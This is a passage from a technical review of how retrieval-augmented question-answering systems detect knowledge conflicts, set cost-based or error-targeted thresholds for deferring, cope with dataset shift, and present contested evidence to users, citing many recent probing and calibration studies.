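Other studies of hidden states show a similar loss of accuracy on new datasets. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, trained probes for three models to detect whether a single statement conflicts with the model's memory. Their training data, MQuAKE, pairs facts with edited versions of them. The probes were 97% to 98% accurate on new examples from MQuAKE and 80% to 89% accurate on three other datasets. The loss is moderate, but the other datasets also consist largely of constructed conflicts.

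Even a probe that detects conflict perfectly would not show which side is wrong. In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) trained conflict probes on Llama-3-8B that were about 80% accurate at the best layer. The same probes had an AUROC close to 0.5 when used to tell wrong answers from right ones. A probe trained on Falcon-7B's errors had an AUROC of 0.655 for errors but 0.517 for conflicts. The change of prompt format between the tasks may explain part of this failure to transfer, but the results support SABER's choice to train on whether each answer is correct instead of whether the two sources disagree.

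In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the prompt. On two standard question sets the probes were 92% to nearly 100% accurate, but each set contained only one of the two kinds of answer. On an unfamiliar dataset where the prompt contradicted the model's memory, their F1 was 0.77 to 0.81. To see whether the probes were only matching words, the researchers also tested them on passages that contained the correct answer in an unrelated context. A linear probe scored 0.724 and a small neural network 0.541, which is close to chance. SABER's predictors are also small neural networks, so they may rely on matching words too.

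A high AUROC on new data can also be misleading, because a probe with random weights can score high too. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, changed a year in short biographies and asked Qwen2.5-7B to split them into separate claims and correct any errors. A probe trained on an older conflict dataset, NQ-Swap, was then tested on distinguishing 108 claims where the model restored the true year from 62 where it copied the false one. Its AUROC at the last layer was 0.98, but when Yen replaced the trained weights with random ones, 95% of the results fell between 0.09 and 0.91. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the trained probe beat random weights only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of drawing the random weights.

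Yen also found that paired data is easy to split incorrectly. NQ-Swap contains a conflicting and a non-conflicting version of each example. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 24%, well below chance, because each test item closely resembled a training item with the opposite label. Keeping each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56%.

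### Probes that predict correctness

The broadest evidence on probes like SABER's comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's output was correct, then tested them on data that differed increasingly from the training data. Their measure is 0 for a random ranking of the answers and 1 for a perfect one. These are the results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

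| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Probability of the answer | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The second column of scores is the probability the model gave to its whole answer, which needs no training. The probe beat this probability only on familiar data. For long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12 on unfamiliar data, and the answer's probability was no better than chance. Two papers add smaller pieces of evidence that probes transfer poorly. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every method it covers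 performs near-randomly on new data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes trained on different tasks have little in common, which would explain why they don't transfer.

SABER mostly uses layers near the middle of the model and averages over many tokens instead of reading one. These practices held up best in Stacey and colleagues' tests. SABER also has about 30 times as much training data as their probes, though they found similar results when they doubled or quadrupled theirs.

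The last column shows their remedy, which relies on the probe for questions similar to its training data and gives more weight to the answer's probability for unfamiliar ones. This is a sensible default for short answers. It would probably help less with misleading documents, where confidence was a poor guide in the health experiment. SABER's probes might keep an advantage there even on new data, but testing this would require unfamiliar misleading documents and a comparison with plain confidence.

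All of these experiments used open models, and those in the tests of correctness had at most 9 billion parameters. The hidden states of larger models may transfer better, but outside researchers cannot read them in most of the strongest models of late 2026. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a workaround in which a separate open model reads the finished response and the probe uses that model's hidden states. SABER's re-reading step could work the same way, but its first step could not, because the separate model's hidden state on the question would reflect its own training rather than what the answering model had learned.

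## Choosing the cut-off between answering and deferring

Whichever score a system uses to rank its answers, it needs a cut-off below which it defers. In the health experiment, Han and colleagues set the cut-off to reach a target coverage, which fixes how many questions the system answers but not how many of those answers are wrong. A service more often knows how serious a mistake is, or what error rate it can accept, and needs a cut-off based on that.

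### The costs of a mistake and a deferral

Suppose a wrong answer costs w, a deferral costs d, and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability e of being wrong, giving it has an expected cost of e × w, while deferring always costs d. Answering is cheaper when

e × w < d, or e < d / w

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

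The following costs are invented. In a service that answers questions about medicines, a deferral takes $10 of a pharmacist's time and a wrong answer does $1,000 of harm on average, so the service should answer only when the probability of error is below 1%. In a trivia app, a deferral sends the user to a search engine, which costs 10 cents in lost patience, and a wrong answer costs 25 cents, so the app should answer whenever the probability of error is below 40%. If an answer is 90% likely to be right, the trivia app should give it and the medicines service should defer.

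The medical cut-off is far stricter than anything in the health experiment. Even when given only the correct page, the six small models got 8.4% of answers wrong on average. A service using them would therefore have to defer most questions unless it could use its score to pick out a group of answers that are almost never wrong.

Chow's rule only needs the estimated probability that an answer is right to be on the correct side of the cut-off. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if a deferral is a fifth as bad as an error, it makes no difference whether an answer is 88% or 96% likely to be right, because both are above 80%. But the conflict-aware score is not a probability. A score of 0.35 could correspond to almost any error rate, so the service has to measure that rate on questions with known answers.

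### When the person can also be wrong

Chow's rule treats d as fixed, as if the pharmacist always gave the right answer. If the pharmacist is wrong with probability q, deferring costs d + q × w, and the system should answer when

e < q + d / w

With the medical costs above and a pharmacist who is wrong 4% of the time, the cut-off rises from 1% to 5%. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if there is no extra cost per deferral, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the proof to several experts, where the system compares itself with the expert most likely to be right on that question.

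The value of q can vary as much as e does. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of error on each of two questions, one about a standard dose and one about a disputed supplement. If the pharmacist is wrong on 2% of dosing questions and 15% of supplement questions, the system should defer the first and answer the second. Contradictory evidence can make a question harder for the reviewer too, so a conflict flag alone does not justify deferral. The service also needs to know how well its reviewers do on flagged questions. The same formula applies when there is no reviewer and the system abstains, with q as the chance that the user still ends up believing something false.

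### Setting a threshold to meet an error target

Many services can't quantify the harm of a mistake but can name an acceptable error rate, such as 10% of the answers given. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe how to choose a threshold that meets such a target. The system answers a set of held-out questions with known answers and scores each answer it gives. For every candidate threshold, the researchers count the answers it would release and the errors among them. Because a low error count could be luck, they calculate an upper bound on each threshold's true error rate and choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target.

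The table shows this with invented counts and a 10% target. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate that would produce as few errors as were counted at least 5% of the time.

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Medium | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| Permissive | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 12.2% |

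The permissive threshold has an observed error rate below 10%, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a true rate above 10%. The method therefore uses the medium threshold.

However, each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so trying several thresholds makes it more likely that at least one bound is. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of candidate thresholds, which must be fixed in advance. With three candidates, the bound for the medium threshold rises to 10.6%, so only the strict threshold passes and the system gives half as many answers.

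Testing the thresholds from strictest to most permissive and stopping at the first failure avoids that loss. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one it tests, which happens at most 5% of the time. Dong and Shinnou cite this method to justify dropping the division in their experiments. But their published algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes, so neither argument fully supports the results they report.

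The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out questions and the future ones are like random draws from the same source. The experiments satisfy this because the researchers split each dataset at random, 100 times. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, without retrieved documents, and scored uncertainty by how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, with a 10% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, the average error rate was between 8.6% and 9.2% for every model. Coverage ranged from 52% for Qwen2.5-3B to almost 100% for Qwen2.5-14B, which was wrong on only 8.8% of all the questions even without deferring.

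The method often found no threshold that met a 5% error target. On TriviaQA, it found none for Vicuna-7B in 99 of the 100 splits. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it found one for Vicuna-13B in only 14 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%, above the target. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts refusing every question as a success, but it means that when a target is barely attainable, most of the thresholds that pass may do so by chance.

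Calibration also cannot repair a score that ranks answers badly. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising a cut-off never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of answers below any cut-off is more accurate than the answers above it. The health models violated this condition when given only an incorrect page, because their most confident quarter of answers was slightly less accurate than their answers overall. In such a case, the method would probably find no acceptable threshold and refuse everything, which is at least safe. This requires the held-out data to contain those misleading pages.

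### When conflict becomes more common

Suppose, as an invented example, that a service has set one threshold for all its questions. It answers 80% of the questions with consistent documents, at 95% accuracy, and 50% of those with contradictory documents, at 70% accuracy. Out of every 100 questions:

| | 10% conflicted | 40% conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean questions answered | 72 of 90 | 48 of 60 |
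| Errors on these | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Conflicted questions answered | 5 of 10 | 20 of 40 |
| Errors on these | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Error rate among all answers | 6.6% | 12.4% |

The model, the threshold and the accuracy on each kind of question are the same in both columns, so the change in mixture alone nearly doubles the error rate. The service would miss a 10% target once more than about 29% of its questions were conflicted. Coverage would fall only from 77% to 68% between the two columns, which an operator could easily overlook. Labelling more of the original questions would not help, because it would only make the estimate for the old mixture more precise.

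*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of failure with school science questions. The researchers set a threshold for a 10% error rate on a set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 random splits for Qwen3-4B and in 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the excesses were probably small, since Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%.

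The experiment's design caused part of the failure, because the researchers defined hard questions as those where the model had low confidence, and the threshold used the same confidence. When they measured difficulty by a different model's confidence, the threshold still missed the target in 31% of the splits for Qwen and 36% for Llama. Even with the mixture unchanged, about one split in ten missed the target, twice the rate the method is supposed to allow. Salem and colleagues attribute this to having only about 586 held-out questions. Another likely cause is that they picked the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried.

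### Separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged questions

With a perfect conflict detector, the service in the invented example could keep its threshold for clean questions and tighten it for conflicted ones until their error rate also fell below 10%. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the two rates, so it would stay below 10% whatever the mix of questions.

To do this, the service needs enough labelled questions in each group. With no errors among n answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls below 10% only when n reaches 29. For both guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence, each is allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, which raises n to 36. If a tenth of questions are flagged and the system answers half of those, getting 36 flagged answers takes about 720 labelled questions. This is a minimum, since a single error would raise the requirement.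 Even five errors in 100 answers give a 95% upper bound of 10.2%, which is above the 10% limit.

Separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged questions also require the share of conflicted questions within each group to stay the same. A detector might flag 80% of conflicted questions and 5% of clean ones. When 10% of all questions are conflicted, real conflicts make up 64% of the flagged group and 2% of the unflagged group. When 40% are conflicted, the shares rise to 91% and 12%. Both groups have become harder, so separate thresholds only reduce the problem. They also don't help with a lone misleading page, which isn't flagged because no other page contradicts it.

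When Salem and colleagues gave each difficulty level its own threshold, neither Qwen nor Llama exceeded the target in any of the 500 splits with additional hard questions. With an unchanged mixture of questions, their full method, which also makes the guarantees hold for all groups at once, lowered coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. A single threshold set to give the same coverage protected the worst group about as well, so most of the safety came from answering less. The practical advantage of using separate thresholds is that the method reaches this level of caution automatically, whereas the single threshold in the comparison was set to match it.

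A service that keeps one threshold for all groups should at least check each group's error rate as well as the average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports, from five image and text datasets, that abstaining more often can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some groups.

Another option is to calculate one threshold on ordinary questions and another on deliberately unfamiliar ones, then apply the stricter of the two to everything. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIFT-JEV* with small models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news item. They trained each model three times and used nine test sets that differed from the calibration data, for 27 tests per model. With a 10% error target, Qwen3-4B missed the target in 6 tests when the stricter threshold was applied only to inputs that looked unfamiliar,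 and in 2 when it was applied to everything. Coverage fell from 60% to 53%. The researchers noticed this after seeing the results and say it still needs to be confirmed.

Saeed and colleagues also tried to detect a changing mixture without labels. They used a test that compared how often each answer came up in the latest 50 decisions with its usual frequency. The test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in the mix of correct answers, while detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed them. A retrieval service could monitor the share of flagged questions in the same way and recalculate its threshold when that share changes.

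### Moving to a different set of questions

Changing the dataset alters much more than the share of conflict. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, were the first in language processing to study trained abstention when the dataset changes. They trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on other data, so no single confidence threshold suited both.

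They trained a calibrator to predict correctness from the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The training data came from SQuAD and a third dataset, different from the one in the test. These are averages over 20 pairs of datasets:

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
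| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The gain almost disappeared when all the test questions came from one source. Passage length differs widely between datasets, and removing it from the inputs cut coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. The calibrator had probably learned, in part, to recognise unfamiliar material and assign it lower confidence. A conflict detector could be useful for the same reason when clean and conflicted questions are mixed. However, Kamath and colleagues measured the best coverage available at 80% accuracy on the test data. They did not test whether a threshold chosen beforehand would reach that accuracy.

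In October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues ran that harder test in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a selector, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-14B, to judge the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions, and used another 500 TriviaQA questions to turn its scores into probabilities. A correct answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ points and an abstention earned none, so answering beat abstaining on average only when the probability of being right exceeded τ. This is Chow's rule with an allowed error probability of 1 − τ. The models had no retrieved documents.

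On new TriviaQA questions, averaged over τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85, the selector answered 30.9% of questions and was wrong on 14.5% of those. The original model's calibrated confidence answered 20.2% and was wrong on 23.0%. The researchers then applied the selector unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries:

| Required probability of being right | Allowed error | Error on TriviaQA | Error on NQ-Open |
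|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

On NQ-Open, its average reward was −0.012, slightly worse than the zero a system would earn by refusing every question. Strict grading caused some of this shortfall by rejecting valid answers with different wording. After a partial check by hand, the reward rose to −0.004, too close to zero to say whether it was better or worse than refusing every question.

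The selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.852 on TriviaQA. The problem was mainly that scores no longer corresponded to the same probabilities. A service in this position may be able to keep its detector and recalculate only the threshold, which takes far fewer labelled questions than training a new detector.

A threshold set on one dataset sometimes works on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers, LongFact, and found that error rates on another, FactScore, stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the stricter ones. A transferred threshold can also be too cautious. When Salem and colleagues applied thresholds from a harder exam to their science questions, Llama answered 29% of them and Qwen answered none. A threshold can fail even on the same questions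 if the prompt changes. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%.

Their results also indicate roughly how many local examples a service would need. With 25 labelled science questions, no threshold for Llama could meet the 10% target at the required confidence. With 50 it answered 28% of the questions, with 100 it answered 56%, and with 500 it answered 70%, about as many as with a full calibration set. Combining those 500 with the questions from the harder exam lowered coverage to 42%.

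## Stating the disagreement instead of abstaining

A system that abstains because its sources disagree tells the user less than it could. Cattan and colleagues give the example "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" Some retrieved pages report small studies in which fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin needs, while another advises people with diabetes against it. If the system abstains, the user sees neither the possible benefit nor the warning. The user will probably search anyway, and may open only one of the pages.

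If researchers have not settled a question, "studies disagree" is the correct answer, so a system that abstains fails on a question it could have answered. Other conflicts have a simple explanation, such as one page being older than the other, but a system that abstains whenever its conflict score is high never gives that explanation. Han and colleagues scored only YES and NO in the health experiment, so its results compare abstaining with giving one of those answers, not with describing the disagreement.

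### Conflict types and the response each calls for

Cattan and colleagues sort search results into five types and propose a response to each, based on how they think a person would reply:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Pages date the *Titanic*'s departure to 10 April 1912 or just April 1912 | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | The "biggest" airport depends on whether one counts land or passengers | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
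| Conflicting opinions or research | Fasting with diabetes | Summarize each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | Pages give 244, 258 and 279 visitors to the International Space Station | Give the newest figure, and mention older ones if useful |
| Misinformation | A page gives the date a television season ended as its release date | Disregard the wrong page |

Abstention is hardest to defend when a fact has changed over time, because publication dates usually show which answer is current. For the space station question, a system can answer "279 as of March 2024", and the user can judge whether that is recent enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models tested in 2025, often hedged needlessly on such questions and on those with no conflict.

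On contested questions, the model had the opposite fault. With an ordinary prompt, only 36.2% of its responses were appropriate. In the failures Cattan and colleagues examined, it gave only one side, or gave several but strongly favoured one. Asking the model to identify the conflict type first raised the share of appropriate responses to 73.3%, and supplying the correct type raised it to 87.9%. But the model identified the type correctly for only about 65% of questions. When there was no conflict, asking for the type slightly lowered the share of appropriate responses, from 78.4% to 74.7%.

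The most important mistake is probably confusing a contested question with a settled one that has a bad source. In one pair of pages from the health experiment, the first warns of "popcorn lung" from vaping, and the second claims that vaping "is not something harmful at all". If a system treats this as a difference of opinion, its neutral summary gives the false page equal standing. To treat it as misinformation, the system has to decide which page to believe, which it could not do when it abstained. Sorting conflicts by type therefore helps most when dates or definitions explain the disagreement. When a settled question has one bad source, the system should correct that source if it has independent grounds, such as much more credible pages on the other side. Without such grounds, abstaining is safer than presenting an even debate.

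One medical topic can include several types of conflict. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for questions about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). The British guideline body NICE now advises against graded exercise therapy, so its earlier guideline recommending it is outdated. NICE also rejects cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment, but the German institute IQWiG appraised the same trial data differently and reports a short-term benefit. Because this second conflict is a real dispute, a good answer attributes each position to its source.

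ARCagent relies on a hand-made register of four known disputes. If a question matches one of them and the retrieved guidelines disagree, the software instructs the model to report both positions. This suits a field with a handful of guidelines that experts can keep up to date, but not the open web. An automated judge gave the system 92.5% on questions about conflicting guidelines, compared with 87.6% for its underlying model, Grok-4.20, without retrieval. But three medical graduate students who rated responses across the whole benchmark gave the system 93.6% and the model alone 94.1%.

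### Judging each document before answering

*From Evidence to Judgment* trains models to handle conflicts on the open web without a register. One of its prompts includes the rule "Disagreement alone is NOT a reason to abstain." The model works in three stages:

1. It labels each document "supports", "partially supports" or "irrelevant", notes the key fact, and rates the source from its web address. "Supports" means that the document clearly answers the question, whichever answer it gives.
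2. It assigns the whole set one of Cattan and colleagues' five types.
3. It writes an answer with citations that follows the policy for that type, or refuses if the documents together do not answer the question.

Both cholesterol pages could get the label "supports", because one says exercise helps and the other denies a direct effect. The model would then report both views or, if one source looked much more credible, correct the other source.

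However, the longest version of the prompt forbids the model from abstaining if any document is labeled "supports", and from using its own knowledge to correct a document. If the search finds only the second cholesterol page, the model has to repeat that page's claim.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 736 questions, 128 of which called for a refusal. They also trained two of the models on the final answers alone, without the three written stages. These are the results with a 40-word prompt that does not mention conflict types:

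| Model | Training | Refusal F1 | Response suits the conflict type | Claims supported and cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.015 | 0.743 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers only | 0.796 | 0.721 | 0.718 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All three stages | 0.934 | 0.795 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.031 | 0.737 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers only | 0.743 | 0.732 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All three stages | 0.881 | 0.768 | 0.837 |

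Training most clearly improves refusal when the evidence is insufficient, and most of that gain comes from training on the answers alone. The written stages add 0.14 for each model. They matter less for the response to a conflict, where the fully trained models beat the untrained ones by only 0.03 to 0.05. The researchers treat differences below 0.034 as noise. Their automated judges agreed only moderately with people on whether a response suited the conflict type (kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.67 between people).

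The refusal scores may be somewhat inflated. All 128 refusal questions come from one earlier collection, which also supplied refusal examples for training, while most of the other questions came with new search results. A model could learn to refuse by recognizing the collection. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the trained models also refused some answerable questions, and those had much weaker evidence. Only 12% to 20% of their documents had the label "supports", compared with about 42% for the answerable questions that the models answered.

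### Keeping the model's answer and the document's

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, apply the same idea to conflicts between the retrieved text and the model's stored knowledge. Their system reports the answer from each. In one test case, the retrieved facts listed George Washington as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti, while the model's stored knowledge included Femi and Seun Kuti as his children.

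The model first uses its own knowledge to write short notes about the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, because a fact that appears every time is more likely to be true than one that appears once. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is and assigns it a phrase, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure, but possibly". The model then writes a two-part answer. If asked about Fela Kuti's child, it might answer that the provided information names George Washington but that, as far as it knows, the child is Femi Kuti.

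If the user needs a single answer, a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate is right. It then adjusts the candidates that come from the document for π, the operator's estimate of how often retrieved documents are right:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of correct contexts in the classifier's training data, which was 0.25. Suppose the classifier gives Washington a probability of 0.20 and Femi Kuti 0.60. With π at 0.25, these probabilities don't change, and the system answers Femi Kuti. With π at 0.75, the odds for Washington rise ninefold, from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69, and the system answers Washington. The system abstains if no candidate's probability exceeds one half. The probabilities in the second case add up to more than one because the method doesn't adjust the probability of the answer from memory, a simplification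 that Pham Van and Tran acknowledge.

They argue that some such prior is unavoidable because the size of a disagreement does not show which side is right. They measured how far the retrieved facts changed Llama-3.1-8B's predictions. When the facts were wrong, the average change was 0.375 if the model's memory was right and 0.367 if it was wrong, a difference well within sampling error. An earlier method, AdaCAD, follows the document more strongly as this change grows. When the model could answer a question from memory but the retrieved facts were wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary prompt.

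The main test used 675 questions, each with four versions of the relevant facts from Wikidata, an online database. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an ordinary prompt scored 70.5 on correct facts and −63.9 on wrong ones, so it would average 3.3 on an even mixture. On that mixture, the best rival method scored about 16 and the new system scored about 37. When 99% of the facts were correct, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points and was not significant. In these comparisons, the system received the true share of correct facts as π, which a real service would have to estimate.

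Pham Van and Tran also counted how often a wrong answer reached the user without any mention of a conflict. These are the results for the Qwen model, as percentages of all questions:

| Facts supplied | Conflict reported | Unwarned errors, ordinary prompt | Unwarned errors, new system | Right answer visible, ordinary prompt | Right answer visible, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 78.5 | 91.7 |
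| Key fact missing | 11.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 44.4 | 78.8 |
| Wrong | 76.9 | 69.2 | 11.1 | 3.4 | 63.6 |
| Correct and wrong together | 38.8 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 75.7 | 89.3 |

Warnings explain only part of the large drop in unwarned errors with wrong facts. Judging by the published scores, the system chose the right answer for about 40% of these questions, chose a wrong one for 22%, and declined to choose for the other 38%. A system can therefore abstain from picking an answer and still state the disagreement by showing the user both candidates.

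False alarms would be common in a service whose documents are mostly right. If one in ten sets of retrieved facts were wrong, the system would report a conflict for about 19% of questions, and the retrieved facts would be correct in 60% of those cases. Users who often see unnecessary warnings may start to ignore them.

The system also did badly on ClashEval, an outside benchmark where 89% of the documents contain a planted error. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored −29.1, so refusing every question would have scored higher. One reason is that π was set to 0.25, more than twice the true share of correct documents. Another is that the classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. On a set of legal questions where the Qwen model's memory was poor, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt.

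### Measuring whether a response admits the conflict

*ConflictScore* tests whether a response reflects the disagreement among its sources. Liu and colleagues use a language model to split the response into claims, then label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Their first score is the share of claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document. Their second is the fraction of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over the claims. Lower is better for both.

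One of the two cholesterol pages supports the single claim "Exercise lowers cholesterol" and the other contradicts it, so that answer gets 1 on the first score and 0.5 on the second. The answer "Exercise can improve cholesterol, although it may not lower it directly" should get 0 on both, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, and each page supports part of this one.

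A reply that attributes each view to its page could still score badly. If the software splits it into "exercise lowers cholesterol" and "exercise does not directly lower cholesterol", a page contradicts each claim, even though the reply states the conflict openly. Liu and colleagues suspect that this affected their own results. They asked three models for short reports on 100 contested topics. Without special instructions, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims had sources on both sides, and detailed instructions to hedge and attribute lowered this only to 50%. For Qwen3-32B, the same instructions raised the share from 54% to 56%.

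Gemini 3.5 Flash detected the underlying conflicts accurately on 2,293 test items, finding 90% of them, and 98% of those it reported were real. But the scores treat all documents as equally reliable, so a false page still counts against a response that rightly rejects it, while a response that repeats a lone false page gets a perfect 0. The scores also cannot show whether a refusal would have been better, because a refusal makes no factual claims to check.

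Telling a model about the conflicts in its first answer can help it choose a better one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the model was only told to be careful with the evidence. Where the software had found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. In one failure, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal.

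### Readers who cannot weigh the two sides

The best argument for abstaining is that a two-sided answer leaves the user to resolve the conflict, and the user may be less able to do so than the model. A user who doesn't know whether vaping is harmful may be unable to tell which page is right. In the health experiment, small models that had to choose were right on about 77% of the contradictory pairs. If readers of a neutral summary picked the right side less often, the summary would leave more people with a false belief than the model's answer would.

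The wording of a summary can also mislead. Pham Van and Tran's system rewards relevant notes, so it can attach "I am confident" to one with an estimated two-in-three chance of being true. In practice, statements with such wording were right 80% of the time for the Qwen model and 71% for Llama. The Qwen model included no hedge in about two thirds of its answers. The order of two pages can change a model's answer, so it might also change which side a summary favours, although none of these studies tested that.

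For a user who has to act, such as someone deciding whether to take two medicines together tonight, the choice between summarizing the disagreement and deferring depends on the same costs as the choice between answering and deferring. The relevant risk is that the user acts on the wrong side after reading the summary. With the invented costs of the medicines service and its fallible pharmacist, the summary is better than a referral only if that risk is below 5%. Few services could count on readers without medical training to be wrong so rarely. In the trivia app, the limit would be 40%.

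A service can also recommend the cautious action, refer the user to a pharmacist and explain what the sources disagree about. ARCagent has a mode for patients that avoids technical language and declines to give specific doses, but it must still attribute both positions in a dispute. Clinicians get a more technical version with references to the guidelines.

These experiments measured the text of answers and did not test how often a two-sided answer misleads readers. Pham Van and Tran state that they did not test whether users notice a warning or act on it, and Chen's raters were medical graduate students, not patients. A direct comparison would randomly assign people without medical training to receive a refusal, a two-sided summary or a single answer to the same health question, then record what they believed and what they decided to do. It should include both contested questions and questions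 with one bad source, because a neutral summary is most likely to mislead when only one side is right.
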